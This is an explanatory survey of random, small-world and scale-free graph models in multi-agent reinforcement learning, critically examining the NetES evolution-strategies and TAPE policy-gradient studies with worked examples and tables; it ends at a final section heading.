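# Random, small-world and scale-free networks among learning agents

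## Three random graph models and what a link between agents can carry

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error at the same time. Agents can also learn from one another, and a network of links determines which agents learn from which. Most systems link every agent to every other, usually through a central controller that gathers results from all agents and sends them all the same update. Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Communication Topologies Between Learning Agents in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a controller has the same effect as a fully connected network.

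Unless every agent in a group is linked to every other, researchers must choose which links to include. Twelve agents allow 2⁶⁶ different networks (about 7 × 10¹⁹), which is too many to try, so researchers mostly compare models that draw the links at random. The Erdős–Rényi (ER) model includes each possible link independently with the same probability. The Watts–Strogatz (WS) model starts from a ring and randomly redirects some of its links. The Barabási–Albert (BA) model adds agents one at a time, and each new agent is more likely to link to agents that already have many links. All three models come from the mathematics and physics of networks.

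### What the agents do

An agent observes part of its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A value estimate is a prediction of total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

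When an action turns out better than the value estimate predicted, the agent changes its parameters slightly to make that action more probable, and when it turns out worse, to make it less probable. This change is a gradient update, and methods that apply it directly to the policy are called policy gradient methods.

With many agents, the comparison becomes hard to interpret. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose common reward is the average of the agents' local rewards. In a team of 100, a change in one agent's local reward moves the common reward by a hundredth as much, so the agent can hardly tell its own contribution from everyone else's. This is one reason to doubt that linking every agent to every other is best.

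### Measuring a graph

A topology is the pattern of links among agents. An adjacency matrix records it as a table with a row and a column for each agent, with a 1 where two agents have a link and a 0 where they have none. A handful of measures describe the pattern:

- An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. A hub is an agent whose degree is far above the average.
- Density is the share of all possible links that are present. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links.
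- Average path length is the mean number of links on the shortest route between two agents.
- Clustering is how often two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. An agent with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours; if three of those pairs have a link, its clustering is 0.5.
- Edge connectivity is the smallest number of links whose removal splits the graph. It can never exceed the lowest degree, since cutting all of one agent's links always isolates that agent.

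### Erdős–Rényi graphs

A random graph on n agents can be made by linking each pair with probability p, independently of all other pairs. In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) mainly studied a slightly different model, in which the number of links is fixed in advance and every way of placing them is equally likely. They gave the independent model as an alternative and said that many of their results are essentially the same for it, although its number of links varies from draw to draw.

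An agent's expected degree is p(n − 1), and the degrees follow a binomial distribution, which is close to Poisson in large sparse graphs. Most agents therefore have a degree near the average. Clustering equals p, because two neighbours of an agent are no more likely to be linked than any other two agents. Paths are short because an agent with k neighbours reaches roughly k² agents in two steps and k³ in three. Albert and Barabási explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* that the average path length therefore grows only like ln n / ln k. In large graphs, one giant connected group forms when the average degree passes 1, and the last agents outside it join only when the average degree reaches about ln n.

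### Watts–Strogatz graphs

The small-world model starts with n agents on a ring, each linked to its K nearest neighbours, K/2 on either side. Each link then has probability q of being rewired, which moves one end to an agent chosen at random, avoiding self-links and duplicates. Most papers call this probability p, but it is unrelated to the p of an ER graph. Rewiring keeps the total number of links at nK/2.

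At q = 0 the graph is a regular lattice, with high clustering and long paths. At q = 1 it is close to an ER graph. As q rises from 0, paths shorten much faster than clustering falls. A single rewired link joins distant parts of the ring and shortens paths for all nearby agents, while clustering falls only gradually, roughly as (1 − q)³. Rewiring a tenth of the links leaves about 73% of the original clustering. The small-world range is the range of q in which clustering is still high and paths are already short. Degrees stay close to K for all q, and no agent has fewer than K/2 links, so WS graphs have essentially no hubs.

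### Barabási–Albert graphs

The scale-free model starts with a few agents, commonly m of them, without links. Agents then join one at a time, and each newcomer makes m links to agents already present. The first newcomer must link to all m. After that, a newcomer picks each agent with probability proportional to that agent's current degree. Agents with an early lead in links therefore tend to gain more, and in Albert and Barabási's approximation an agent's degree grows with the square root of the group's size.

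The resulting degree distribution is called "scale-free" because it has a power-law tail, in which the share of agents with degree k falls off like 1/k³. With m = 2, half of the agents in a large BA graph have two neighbours, while about one in 70 has 20 or more. In an ER graph with the same average degree of four, only about one agent in a hundred million would have 20 neighbours. Albert and Barabási also found that growth without preference for the well connected gives an exponential tail, while preference without growth gives a power law only for a while, before the graph fills up. In their simulations with average degree four, BA graphs had somewhat shorter paths than ER graphs and about five times the clustering, though that clustering still shrinks towards zero as the graph grows.

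### Baselines, and an example with 12 agents

Experiments usually compare these models with simpler graphs. A fully connected graph links every pair of agents. An edgeless graph has no links, so each agent learns alone. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours. In a random regular graph, every agent has the same degree but its neighbours are random, which helps separate the effect of random wiring from that of unequal degrees.

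The table gives the typical properties of each graph when it is large. For the three random models and the random regular graph, it also assumes that the graph is sparse. The last column gives the number of links among 12 agents. In *TAPE*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 graphs from each of the three random models for teams of this size.

| Graph | Degrees | Average path length | Clustering | Links among 12 agents |
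|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, p = 0.3 | Near the average | Short | Low | 19.8 on average |
| WS, K = 4, few links rewired | Nearly equal | Short | High | 24 |
| BA, m = 2 | Very unequal, with hubs | Short | Low, but above ER | 20 |
| Random regular, degree 4 | Equal | Short | Low | 24 |
| Ring | Equal | Long, about n/4 | 0 | 12 |
| Fully connected | Equal | 1 | 1 | 66 |
| Edgeless | 0 | No paths | 0 | 0 |

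The ER figure is a mean, 0.3 times the 66 possible links. The number of links has a standard deviation of the square root of 66 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 3.7, so roughly 97 draws in 100 have between 12 and 27 links. The other two models fix the number of links. A BA graph started from m unlinked agents has m(n − m), here 2 × 10, and a WS graph has nK/2.

A comparison of the families must hold density fixed. The WS graph in the table has about a fifth more links than the average ER graph. If a WS team then did better, the reason might be its clustering or simply the extra links, and we could not tell which from the experiment.

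Matching the number of links across the three models is hard with small teams. As m rises from 1 to 6, a BA graph of 12 agents can have 11, 20, 27, 32, 35 or 36 links, and larger values of m only repeat these counts. A WS graph of the same size can have 12, 24, 36, 48 or 60, so the two match only at 36. The ER model can match any count if the experimenter uses Erdős and Rényi's first version, which fixes the number of links. If only the average density matches, the models still differ in how much density varies between draws, and that variation may affect learning.

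### Why small or dense graphs lose their character

The names "small-world" and "scale-free" describe large, sparse graphs. In a ring lattice of 1,000 agents with 10 neighbours each, the average path length is about 50 and clustering is 0.67, compared with about 3 and 0.01 in an ER graph of equal density. Adding a few shortcuts to this lattice greatly shortens its paths. With 12 agents and four neighbours each, shortcuts can barely shorten paths, because the lattice's average path length is already 1.9, compared with about 1.8 in an ER graph of equal density. Clustering is 0.5 in this lattice and about 0.36 in the ER graph.

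With only 12 agents, hubs also do little to distinguish a BA graph from an ER graph. The square-root rule, which is only rough at this size, gives the oldest newcomer in the BA graph about six neighbours, but an ER graph with p = 0.3 also contains, on average, about one agent with six or more. BA graphs are always connected, whereas about one ER graph in five has at least one agent with no neighbours, even though the average degree of 3.3 is above ln 12, or 2.5, the level at which large ER graphs become connected.

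High density also makes the network families more alike, whatever the number of agents. When half of all possible links are present, the average agent is linked to half the group, so even an agent linked to everyone has only about twice the average degree. That range is too narrow for a power law. Path lengths are similar too. Among 100 agents at that density, the unrewired ring lattice and the ER graph both have an average path length of about 1.5. Adjodah and colleagues compared their families at an average density of 0.5. Matching the number of links makes the comparison fairer, but at that density an effect of hubs or shortcuts would be hard to detect.

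### What a link can carry

Two studies can use the same ER graph and mean quite different things by a link.

In NetES (Adjodah and colleagues), neighbours share their policy parameters and the rewards those parameters earned, and each agent uses these to update its own parameters. In TAPE (Lou and colleagues), a link carries a partner's utility, which is its estimated contribution to the team's reward, and the agent includes that utility in its own policy update. One agent may include another's utility without the reverse being true, so the links are directed and 12 agents have 132 possible links instead of 66.

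A link can also carry stored experience, such as records of what an agent did in a situation and what reward followed, which a neighbour can then learn from as if it were its own. It can carry a numerical estimate, which neighbours average with theirs until the group agrees. In studies of cooperation, a link often means that two neighbours play a game in which each one's payoff depends on what both do. Among language models, a link carries text. In *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), language models exchange written messages with their neighbours in rounds to complete tasks such as electing a single leader. The main benchmark uses small-world and scale-free graphs, among others, of 4, 8 and 16 agents. An agent in a group of four can have at most three neighbours, so "scale-free" there refers to the method used to generate the graph and hardly describes the graph itself.

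Which graph works well depends on what its links carry, so results for one kind of link are at most weak evidence about another. When a group is searching for a better solution, differences between agents are useful, and a graph that spreads the current favourite quickly may end the search too early. A group averaging noisy measurements needs fast spread, because the differences between its agents are error.

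The task, not the designer, determines the links in an influence graph, which describes who affects whom in the environment. In one task that Rashwan and colleagues use, two firefighters have a link if they can act on the same house. Their method sends credit for rewards along the graph, with less weight for distant agents.

### When the graph is in use, and for how long

Some graphs matter only during training. TAPE uses its links to shape the policy updates, but not when the trained agents act. NetES goes further, since its evaluation takes the parameters of the single best agent and runs them alone. Grötschla and colleagues do no training, and their language models need the links to solve the task at all. Many methods fall between these cases and give agents more information during training than when they act. For instance, Rashwan and colleagues let the value estimate use the state of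 the whole system during training, while each policy acts only on local information.

A graph may also stay fixed or change during training. NetES takes its graph as an input and keeps it throughout, so a hub remains a hub and an unlucky draw affects the whole run. TAPE draws a new graph at every training iteration, so over many iterations each ordered pair of agents is linked about a fraction p of the time, and no agent is permanently central. With fixed graphs, the spread of 3.7 links in the 12-agent example is noise between runs that the experimenter has to average out. Redrawing the graph exposes every run to both sparse and dense patterns, and this variety could be part of why a method works.

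### Four kinds of robustness

"Robust" can refer to at least four different properties of a topology, and a graph that has one may lack another.

Results are robust to random seeds if they vary little when the experiment is repeated with different seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and changing it can change the starting parameters, the agents' exploratory actions and the graph itself. Measuring robustness takes repeated runs, and the deep learning studies have few. Adjodah and colleagues report averages over six runs, and Lou and colleagues ran each algorithm four times on StarCraft combat tasks.

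A team is robust to partners' mistakes if one agent's poor actions do little damage to what the others learn. When one agent acts badly, the shared value estimate may drop, and the others may wrongly learn that their own good actions were bad. More links can make this worse because each mistake then reaches more agents.

A group is robust to the loss of agents or links if it still performs when some of them disappear. Extra links usually help with this kind of robustness, and edge connectivity gives a first measure of it. A ring, for example, stays connected after losing any one link, but losing any two splits it. The effect also depends on whether the losses are random or aimed at hubs. If a method uses its graph only during training, losing a link afterwards has no effect.

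The last kind applies to groups that have settled on a convention, such as a common name for an object. A committed minority of agents may use a rival convention and never give it up. The group is robust to this minority if the established convention survives. Robustness is usually measured by how large the minority must be before everyone else switches.

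## Sharing parameters: the first comparison in deep reinforcement learning

Adjodah and colleagues made the first comparison of ER, WS and BA graphs in deep reinforcement learning with NetES (Networked Evolution Strategies), which they developed between 2017 and 2020. Each agent practises alone in its own copy of a simulator, not as part of a team, and shares what it finds over the graph's links in a common search for one good policy. ER graphs did best, and 1,000 agents on an ER graph beat 1,000 fully connected agents on all five tasks, once by a factor of nine. These results are weaker evidence for ER graphs than they appear, mainly because the fully connected baseline was poor and the group compared the three families on only one task.

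### Evolution strategies

NetES builds on evolution strategies (ES), a way of training a policy without calculating gradients through it. OpenAI's plain-language introduction, *Evolution strategies*, describes the policy as a black box that takes parameters as input and outputs a single number, the total reward. The method has little to do with biological evolution, despite its name.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used ES to train neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Each iteration has three steps:

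1. Make N copies of the current parameters θ and add random noise to each. Copy i becomes θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Run each copy for one episode, which is a complete attempt at the task, and record its total reward Rᵢ.
3. Move θ towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly:

θ ← θ + (α / Nσ²) Σᵢ Rᵢ · σεᵢ

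Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far θ moves. The formula follows from the objective of ES, which is the average reward of the noisy copies rather than the reward at θ. The gradient of that average is the mean of Rε/σ, and the sum estimates this mean from N samples. Salimans and colleagues also replace the rewards with ranks, so that one episode with an extreme reward cannot dominate the update.

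Suppose a policy has a single parameter, with θ = 0 and σ = 1, and three copies have the values 1, 0.5 and −1. If higher values earn more reward, their rank-based weights are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1, so with N = 3, θ increases by α/3.

Each copy can run on its own processor, or worker. Each worker has the others' random seeds, so it can regenerate all the noise, and the workers need to exchange only one number per episode. This makes ES easy to spread over many machines. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues took 10 minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk, compared with about 11 hours on 18 cores. In their algorithm every worker sends its reward to every other worker, so the network is fully connected, as it is with a central controller.

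### From one set of parameters to many

Adjodah and colleagues adapt ES to networks in three steps. They first rewrite the noise as a difference between two positions, σεᵢ = (θ + σεᵢ) − θ. The ES update is then a reward-weighted average of the differences between the positions tried and the current position.

Next, they give each agent its own parameters. Agent j now measures every difference from its own position, so the difference becomes (θᵢ + σεᵢ) − θⱼ. Finally, they multiply each term by the entry aᵢⱼ of the adjacency matrix, which removes the agents that j has no link to:

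θⱼ ← θⱼ + (α / Nσ²) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ Rᵢ (θᵢ + σεᵢ − θⱼ)

An agent counts as its own neighbour here. If every aᵢⱼ is 1 and all agents have the same parameters, the formula reduces to ordinary ES.

Suppose the three copies in the earlier example are agents 1, 2 and 3, all starting from θ = 0, with no link between agents 1 and 3. Agent 2 still uses all three results and moves up by α/3. Agents 1 and 3 each lose a term worth 0.5 and move up by only α/6. After one update the agents have different parameters, and agent 2, which has the most neighbours, has moved furthest.

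In a fully connected group, every agent takes the same step, even if the agents start from different places, because the centred ranks add up to zero and the term containing θⱼ cancels. The steps differ only when links are missing. Drawing on research into how people and simulated agents search together, the researchers hoped that clusters of agents would explore different regions at the same time.

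### The algorithm

The graph stays fixed while NetES repeats these steps:

1. Every agent adds noise to its parameters and runs one episode.
2. With probability 0.8, a broadcast takes place, in which all agents replace their parameters with those of the agent that scored best.
3. If there is no broadcast, each agent updates its parameters from its neighbours' results with the formula above.

The method includes a broadcast because an agent that learns only from its neighbours has fewer results to combine. The broadcast regularly resets every agent to the best parameters found so far. Other methods use similar copying to balance local and global search.

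Separate parameters make communication harder because an agent needs its neighbours' parameters as well as their scores, and shared seeds no longer supply the parameters directly. In *How to Organize your Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues, 2018), an iteration with 1,000 agents took about 60 seconds for NetES and 50 seconds for ES. Removing links therefore did not save time per iteration, although it might on a system where sending data takes most of the time.

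### Results

Adjodah and colleagues compared the families on Ant-v1, a task in which a four-legged body learns to walk in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They chose it because it ran fastest. With 100 agents, an average density of 0.5 and six runs per family, ER graphs scored highest, followed by BA graphs, WS graphs and then the fully connected graph. They plot the scores on a scale from 2,000 to 3,500 but don't give separate numbers for each family. After this comparison, they dropped BA and WS graphs and ran all their remaining experiments with ER graphs.

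The main experiment compared ER and fully connected groups of 1,000 agents on five walking and running tasks. From time to time the researchers paused training and ran the best agent's parameters without noise for 1,000 episodes. Each run's result was its highest average score once learning had levelled off. The last column of the table shows any scores that Salimans and colleagues had already reported for plain ES.

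| Task | Fully connected | ER | Gain | Earlier plain ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (MuJoCo) | 4,496 | 4,938 | 9.8% | – |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 1,571 | 7,014 | 346.3% | 2,386 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 1,506 | 3,811 | 153.1% | 3,403 |
| Humanoid (MuJoCo) | 762 | 6,847 | 798.6% | 6,000 |
| Humanoid (Roboschool) | 364 | 429 | 17.9% | – |

All five differences are statistically significant by the group's 95% confidence intervals. The gains vary greatly, even between two versions of the humanoid task in different simulators.

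Adjodah and colleagues also asked how many fully connected agents were needed to match an ER group. On the Roboschool humanoid, 1,000 ER agents did about as well as 3,000 fully connected ones. NetES with 1,000 agents also took about half as long per iteration as ES with 3,000, which took more than two minutes.

On the same task, ER groups did better as their density fell. The research group's first study of the idea, *Improved Learning in Evolution Strategies via Sparser Inter-Agent Network Topologies* (Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues, 2017), had already found this trend. ER graphs outperformed the fully connected graph by up to 26% in that study, and by 5% even at a density of 0.9. The fastest network reached the fully connected group's final level in 220 iterations, while the fully connected group took 320.

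The researchers in that first study also tested graphs made of several sparse random clusters with few links between them. The best of these gained 33.5%, more than any plain ER graph, but they ran each clustered graph only once, and the best of many single runs is partly luck. Groups with the fewest links were too sparse to learn, even with very frequent broadcasts. In the best networks, each agent exchanged results with 4–10% of the others.

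The group's own results suggest that a sparse graph works better than a dense one unless it leaves agents with too few neighbours to find a useful direction, and that clusters may help further. The results therefore do not show that a plain ER graph is the best possible choice.

### What the controls establish

NetES adds a graph, separate parameters and broadcasts to ES. To check whether broadcasts alone could explain the gains, Adjodah and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on the Roboschool humanoid task using a graph with no edges. They tried broadcast probabilities from 0 to 1, and the agents learned practically nothing.

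This is a weak test of what broadcasts contribute. An agent without neighbours has only its own result to learn from, and since the formula still divides by N, its step shrinks to about a thousandth of the usual sum. A group of such agents would probably fail for that reason alone. Broadcasts could still be very useful to agents with neighbours.

The second control is better. The researchers ran four versions of a fully connected group of 100 agents on Ant-v1, with shared or separate parameters and with or without broadcasts, and the ER group beat all four. So separate parameters and broadcasts do not help on their own, but something about removing links does. However, removing a link also changes the length of an agent's step, and the controls do not account for this.

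### Density and step size

The published formula divides by N, however many neighbours an agent has. At a density of 0.5, an agent adds up about half as many terms as a fully connected agent, so its average step is about half as long when all agents start from the same parameters. Adjodah and colleagues used the same learning rate for every graph, so in the formula a lower density also lowers the effective learning rate. The density experiment may therefore have partly tested the effect of different learning rates. In BA graphs, step length also varies within the graph, because hubs take longer steps than other agents.

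Whether this happened depends on the code, which the papers' formulas don't reliably describe. The proof in the main paper's appendix divides by each agent's degree instead of N. The 2017 version prints the parameter difference in the wrong order, which would push agents away from successful neighbours.

The optimizer, the part of the program that turns the estimated gradient into a step, also matters. In 2018 Adjodah and colleagues said they had built on OpenAI's released ES code, which uses the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If NetES kept Adam, the optimizer would cancel most of the effect of a constant factor such as one half, and the concern would largely disappear. A direct test would be to run the fully connected group at half the learning rate, or to divide each agent's sum by its number of neighbours.

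### How often the graph acts

With a broadcast probability of 0.8, agents use the graph in only one iteration in five. A result crosses one link per graph update, so it can cross a second link before the next broadcast only if the following iteration also uses the graph, which happens one time in five. Path length is therefore unlikely to matter much, and clusters of agents have almost no time to explore separate regions. This makes the group's explanation for the success of NetES hard to accept at these settings.

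A simpler explanation is that the graph gives each agent a different sample of the group's results. After a broadcast, all agents have the same parameters. One graph update then turns them into 1,000 slightly different candidates, and the next broadcast picks the best one. If this is how NetES works, the benefit comes from choosing among varied candidates, and almost any source of variety might work. One could test this by letting each agent use a fresh random half of the group at every update, which would make the candidates vary about as much without a lasting graph.

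The families could still differ under this explanation. In a WS graph with few rewired links, agents next to each other on the ring share nearly all their neighbours. They make almost the same update, so the broadcast has fewer distinct candidates to choose from. In an ER graph with a density of 0.5, two agents share only about half of their neighbours. This would fit with ER graphs scoring better on Ant-v1, although we can infer little from it about what happens when agents use a graph continuously.

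As printed, the algorithm broadcasts the best agent's parameters without the noise that helped earn the score. A second broadcast in a row would then change nothing, because the agents would already be identical. At a broadcast probability of 0.8, 64% of iterations would be idle. More frequent broadcasts should therefore slow learning, yet in 2017 Adjodah and colleagues found little difference in reward or learning speed for probabilities above 0.5. The code may instead copy the parameters with the noise included, which would make each broadcast a search step.

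### Too dense to tell the families apart

Even if the agents used the graph in every iteration, 100 agents at a density of 0.5 would be a poor setting for comparing the three models. A BA graph needs m = 45 to contain half of the 4,950 possible links (45 × 55 = 2,475), which is close to the model's maximum of 2,500 links at m = 50. Growth starts with 45 unlinked agents, and the second newcomer must link to 45 of the 46 agents present, so the preference for well-connected agents has little effect, at least early on. Distances also hardly differ, since almost every pair of agents is within two links in all three models.

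The density is uncertain. In the 2018 preprint, Adjodah and colleagues gave it as 0.2 for all families and group sizes, while the main paper gives 0.5 for all experiments. The five-task table is identical in both papers, so one of the two densities must be wrong for that table. The density also matters for comparing families, because the graphs would be easier to tell apart at 0.2. At that density, a ring lattice of 100 agents would have an average path length of about 3, compared with 1.8 in an ER graph.

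### A weak baseline

The largest gains in the table come from tasks on which the fully connected group did badly. Plain ES is also fully connected, so the results of Salimans and colleagues provide an outside check on that group's scores. Their plain ES scored 2,386 on HalfCheetah, 3,403 on Hopper and 6,000 on the MuJoCo humanoid, while the fully connected NetES baseline scored 1,571, 1,506 and 762.

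If the earlier scores are used as the baseline, the ER group's gain falls from 153% to 12% on Hopper and from 799% to 14% on the humanoid. On HalfCheetah it remains large, at 194%. Even these gains may be too high, because Salimans and colleagues measured how long ES took to reach a target, and ES might have kept improving after that. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the target was another algorithm's final score. ES reached it after only 2.9 million simulation steps on HalfCheetah, compared with about 32 million on Hopper.

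The comparison is rough because the two studies used somewhat different set-ups. Salimans and colleagues restricted each of the hopper's actions to 10 levels to encourage exploration, and the number of episodes per update may also have differed. But Adjodah and colleagues used the earlier study's neural network and settings, and Salimans helped them replicate the OpenAI results, so it is unclear why their baseline fell so far short.

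The fully connected runs may have become stuck at poor solutions that a more varied group could escape, which would be a real advantage of the sparse links in NetES. But the way the researchers measured results could also have contributed to the difference. They treated a run as finished when its moving average over 50 episodes changed by no more than 5%, so a temporary plateau could have counted as the end. They also recorded the highest evaluation of each run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

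On the two tasks without an earlier ES score, the gains are 9.8% and 17.9%. Together with the corrected figures for Hopper and the humanoid, these results make 10–20% a more believable estimate of the usual advantage than the headline 799%. An improvement of that size would still be useful, but a difference in learning rates could plausibly produce it.

### After NetES

All the evidence for ER graphs in ES described here comes from one research group, whose papers partly report the same experiments. The policies were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the largest sparse graph had 1,000 agents. NetES is best read as an early demonstration that the choice of graph might matter in deep reinforcement learning. It does not show how that choice would affect today's much larger models.

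The US patent *Methods and apparatus for communication network* (Adjodah, 2021) describes choosing the density of a sparse ER network to improve learning, for instance across fleets of autonomous vehicles.

Duan, Shao and colleagues (2023) later arranged parallel copies of a more elaborate ES algorithm in a hierarchy, in *Distributed Evolution Strategies with Multi-Level Learning for Large-Scale Black-Box Optimization*. Their design also moves away from a single shared search, but it uses levels instead of a random graph, so it cannot test the ranking of the three families.

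## Sharing goals: random coalitions in policy gradients

NetES agents practise alone, so one agent's bad attempt never lowers another's score. When a team shares a reward, a bad attempt by one agent lowers everyone's score and distorts what the others learn. To limit this effect, TAPE (Topology-based multi-Agent Policy gradiEnt), which Lou and colleagues published at AAAI in 2024, uses a random graph to decide whose contributions each agent counts. ER graphs again performed best, but the graph types were compared on only one StarCraft map. The proposed explanation, that ER graphs are more varied, depends heavily on how the researchers sampled their graphs.

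### How one agent's mistake misleads another

Lou and colleagues introduce the problem with a game in which agents A and B each act once and receive the same reward:

| | B plays a₀ | B plays a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| A plays a₀ | 2 | −4 |
| A plays a₁ | −1 | 0 |

The best outcome is for both to play a₀. Suppose A has nearly learned this and plays a₁ only with a small probability ε. Many methods train such a team with a centralized critic, a network that estimates the team's value from everyone's actions. COMA, one of these methods, gives each action an advantage: the value of what the team did, minus the average value if A had drawn its action again from its policy while B's action stayed the same. When A correctly plays a₀ and B errs, A's advantage is

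−4 − [(1 − ε)(−4) + ε · 0] = −4ε

This is negative, so A makes its correct action less likely. The name for this effect is centralized-decentralized mismatch (CDM).

Individual critics avoid this by estimating the value of each agent's own actions, averaged over the partner's actions. But they can lead to poor coordination. If both agents start by choosing actions at random, a₀ is worth −1 to A and a₁ is worth −0.5, while for B a₀ is worth 0.5 and a₁ is worth −2. A therefore learns to choose a₁ and B learns to choose a₀, and together they earn −1.

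Both problems are less serious in this game than they look. When B plays a₀, A's advantage for a₀ is 3ε, so A still learns the right action on average as long as B errs less than three times in seven. CDM should do most harm early in training, when partners act almost at random, and in large teams, where at least one agent usually errs. If each of an agent's nine partners errs a tenth of the time, all nine act correctly only 39% of the time.

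The individual critics lead the agents to the joint action worth −1 only if both agents change their policies in one jump. With small steps, B moves towards a₀ much faster than A moves away from it. Once B plays a₀ more than 4/7 of the time, a₀ becomes the better action for A as well, and the pair should end up earning 2.

There is still an underlying trade-off, which Wang, Deng and Ren (2025) trace to the form of the critic in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition*. If the team's value is a weighted sum of the agents' own values, each agent can learn from its own part, but the sum cannot represent how one agent's action changes the value of another's. A nonlinear combination can represent this, but then every agent has to learn from the whole team's value, and CDM returns.

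### Coalition utility and coalition Q

TAPE comes in two versions, each of which adds a graph to an existing method. Stochastic TAPE builds on DOP (Decomposed Off-Policy), which uses the weighted sum:

Q_tot = Σⱼ kⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + b, with every kⱼ ≥ 0

Agent j's utility Uⱼ is the amount by which its action beat the average of its own policy, with all other actions held fixed. Because Q_tot is a sum, the other agents' terms cancel, which leaves

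Uⱼ = kⱼ [Qⱼ(aⱼ) − the average of Qⱼ over j's policy]

A DOP agent makes an action more or less likely according to its own utility alone. In TAPE it uses the coalition utility instead, which adds up the utilities of everyone it has a link to:

coalition utility of agent i = Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ Uⱼ

E is the adjacency matrix, with Eᵢᵢ = 1 because an agent always counts its own utility. Suppose agent 1's action has a utility of 1, while agents 2 and 3 have utilities of −3 and 0.5. On its own, agent 1 makes its action more likely. With a link to agent 3, it does so more strongly, since the total is 1.5. With a link to agent 2, the total is −2, so agent 1 makes a good action less likely because agent 2's action was bad. A link therefore brings CDM back, but only from one chosen partner. Since a partner's utility doesn't depend on agent 1's own action, these extra terms average out to zero over many samples,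 so they add variance but no bias.

Deterministic TAPE builds on PAC, a method that combines the agents' values with a nonlinear mixing network, f_mix. Each PAC agent adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises the team's value. TAPE replaces that value with a separate one for each agent, the coalition Q, which sets the inputs of all agents outside the coalition to zero:

coalition Q of agent i = f_mix(s, Eᵢ₁Q₁, …, EᵢₙQₙ)

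where s is the state of the environment. A zero is not quite the same as leaving an agent out, because the network treats it as an agent whose value happens to be 0. The mask may also do less than its purpose suggests. PAC's team value comes from a monotonic network, meaning that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the result. If f_mix is that network, masking the partners can change how far an agent moves in a given situation, but not in which direction.

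Of the two base methods, DOP corresponds to an edgeless graph and PAC to a fully connected one. Lou and colleagues therefore expect that adding links to DOP will improve cooperation and that removing links from PAC will reduce CDM.

The graph affects only these training updates. In each training cycle of stochastic TAPE, the agents play some episodes, the critic learns from them, the program draws a new ER graph, and all agents use that graph to update their policies. The published pseudocode for the deterministic version has no step for drawing a graph, so it is less clear when that version draws one.

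Because the links are directed, two agents count each other's utilities in only 9% of updates when p = 0.3. Only one counts the other's in 42% of updates, and neither does in 49%. A TAPE coalition is thus usually one-sided, although Lou and colleagues describe linked agents as maximizing each other's utilities.

### Results against the base methods

The experiments begin with three harder versions of the two-agent game, in which each agent has three actions. If both agents choose their first action, the team earns 4. If only the first agent does, the team loses 8 in the easy version and 16 in the other two. If only the second agent does, the team loses 1. All other outcomes earn nothing, except that in the hard version the team earns 1 when both agents choose their second action, which is a local optimum.

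Trained for 10,000 episodes with p = 0.7, stochastic TAPE learned the best joint policy even in the hard version. DOP was far slower, and COMA's speed was between the two. QMIX did badly because its monotonic mixing network only suits games where an agent's best action is the same whatever its partner does. COMA's advantage over DOP fits the idea that agents need to take account of each other in such games. But the games have only two agents, which allow just four directed graphs, so the results don't help in choosing between ER, WS and BA.

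In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food, and some items can only be collected by several agents together. With two agents who had to collect every item together, stochastic TAPE did best. With four agents on a larger grid, only PAC and deterministic TAPE learned to collect food at all, and deterministic TAPE did better than PAC. Stochastic TAPE failed there, as did DOP, its base method, so adding links to a weak base method was not enough.

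The main test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights a team controlled by the game. Lou and colleagues used six maps, five million training steps per run and four random seeds. Deterministic TAPE performed best overall, with a noticeable lead on 6h_vs_8z, one of the hardest maps. Both versions of TAPE improved on their base methods, while COMA won no battles on any map.

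The table shows the link probability p for each map. An agent in a team of n has p(n − 1) partners on average. Most maps are named for the units on each side, so in 5m_vs_6m, five marines fight six.

| Map | Agents | p, stochastic | Average partners | p, deterministic | Average partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
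| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| corridor | 6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Stochastic TAPE used very few links. On 2c_vs_64zg, it beat every method except deterministic TAPE, even though its graph had no links in 81% of updates. In those updates TAPE was identical to DOP, yet DOP struggled on this map. It is surprising that a link so rarely present would make such a difference, and with four runs per method, some of the gap could be luck.

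Tuning may also have contributed. Lou and colleagues chose p separately for each map, using either 0.1 or 0.3 for the stochastic version and either 0.5 or 0.7 for the deterministic one. They ran the baselines with their recommended settings on all maps, except for the number of parallel environments. Picking the better of two settings on each map gives TAPE an advantage, though probably a small one.

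TAPE also outperformed InfoPG, in which neighbours exchange information while they act, by a wide margin on all six maps. But InfoPG trains its agents without a central critic, so this result has little to do with the choice of graph.

### ER, WS and BA on one map

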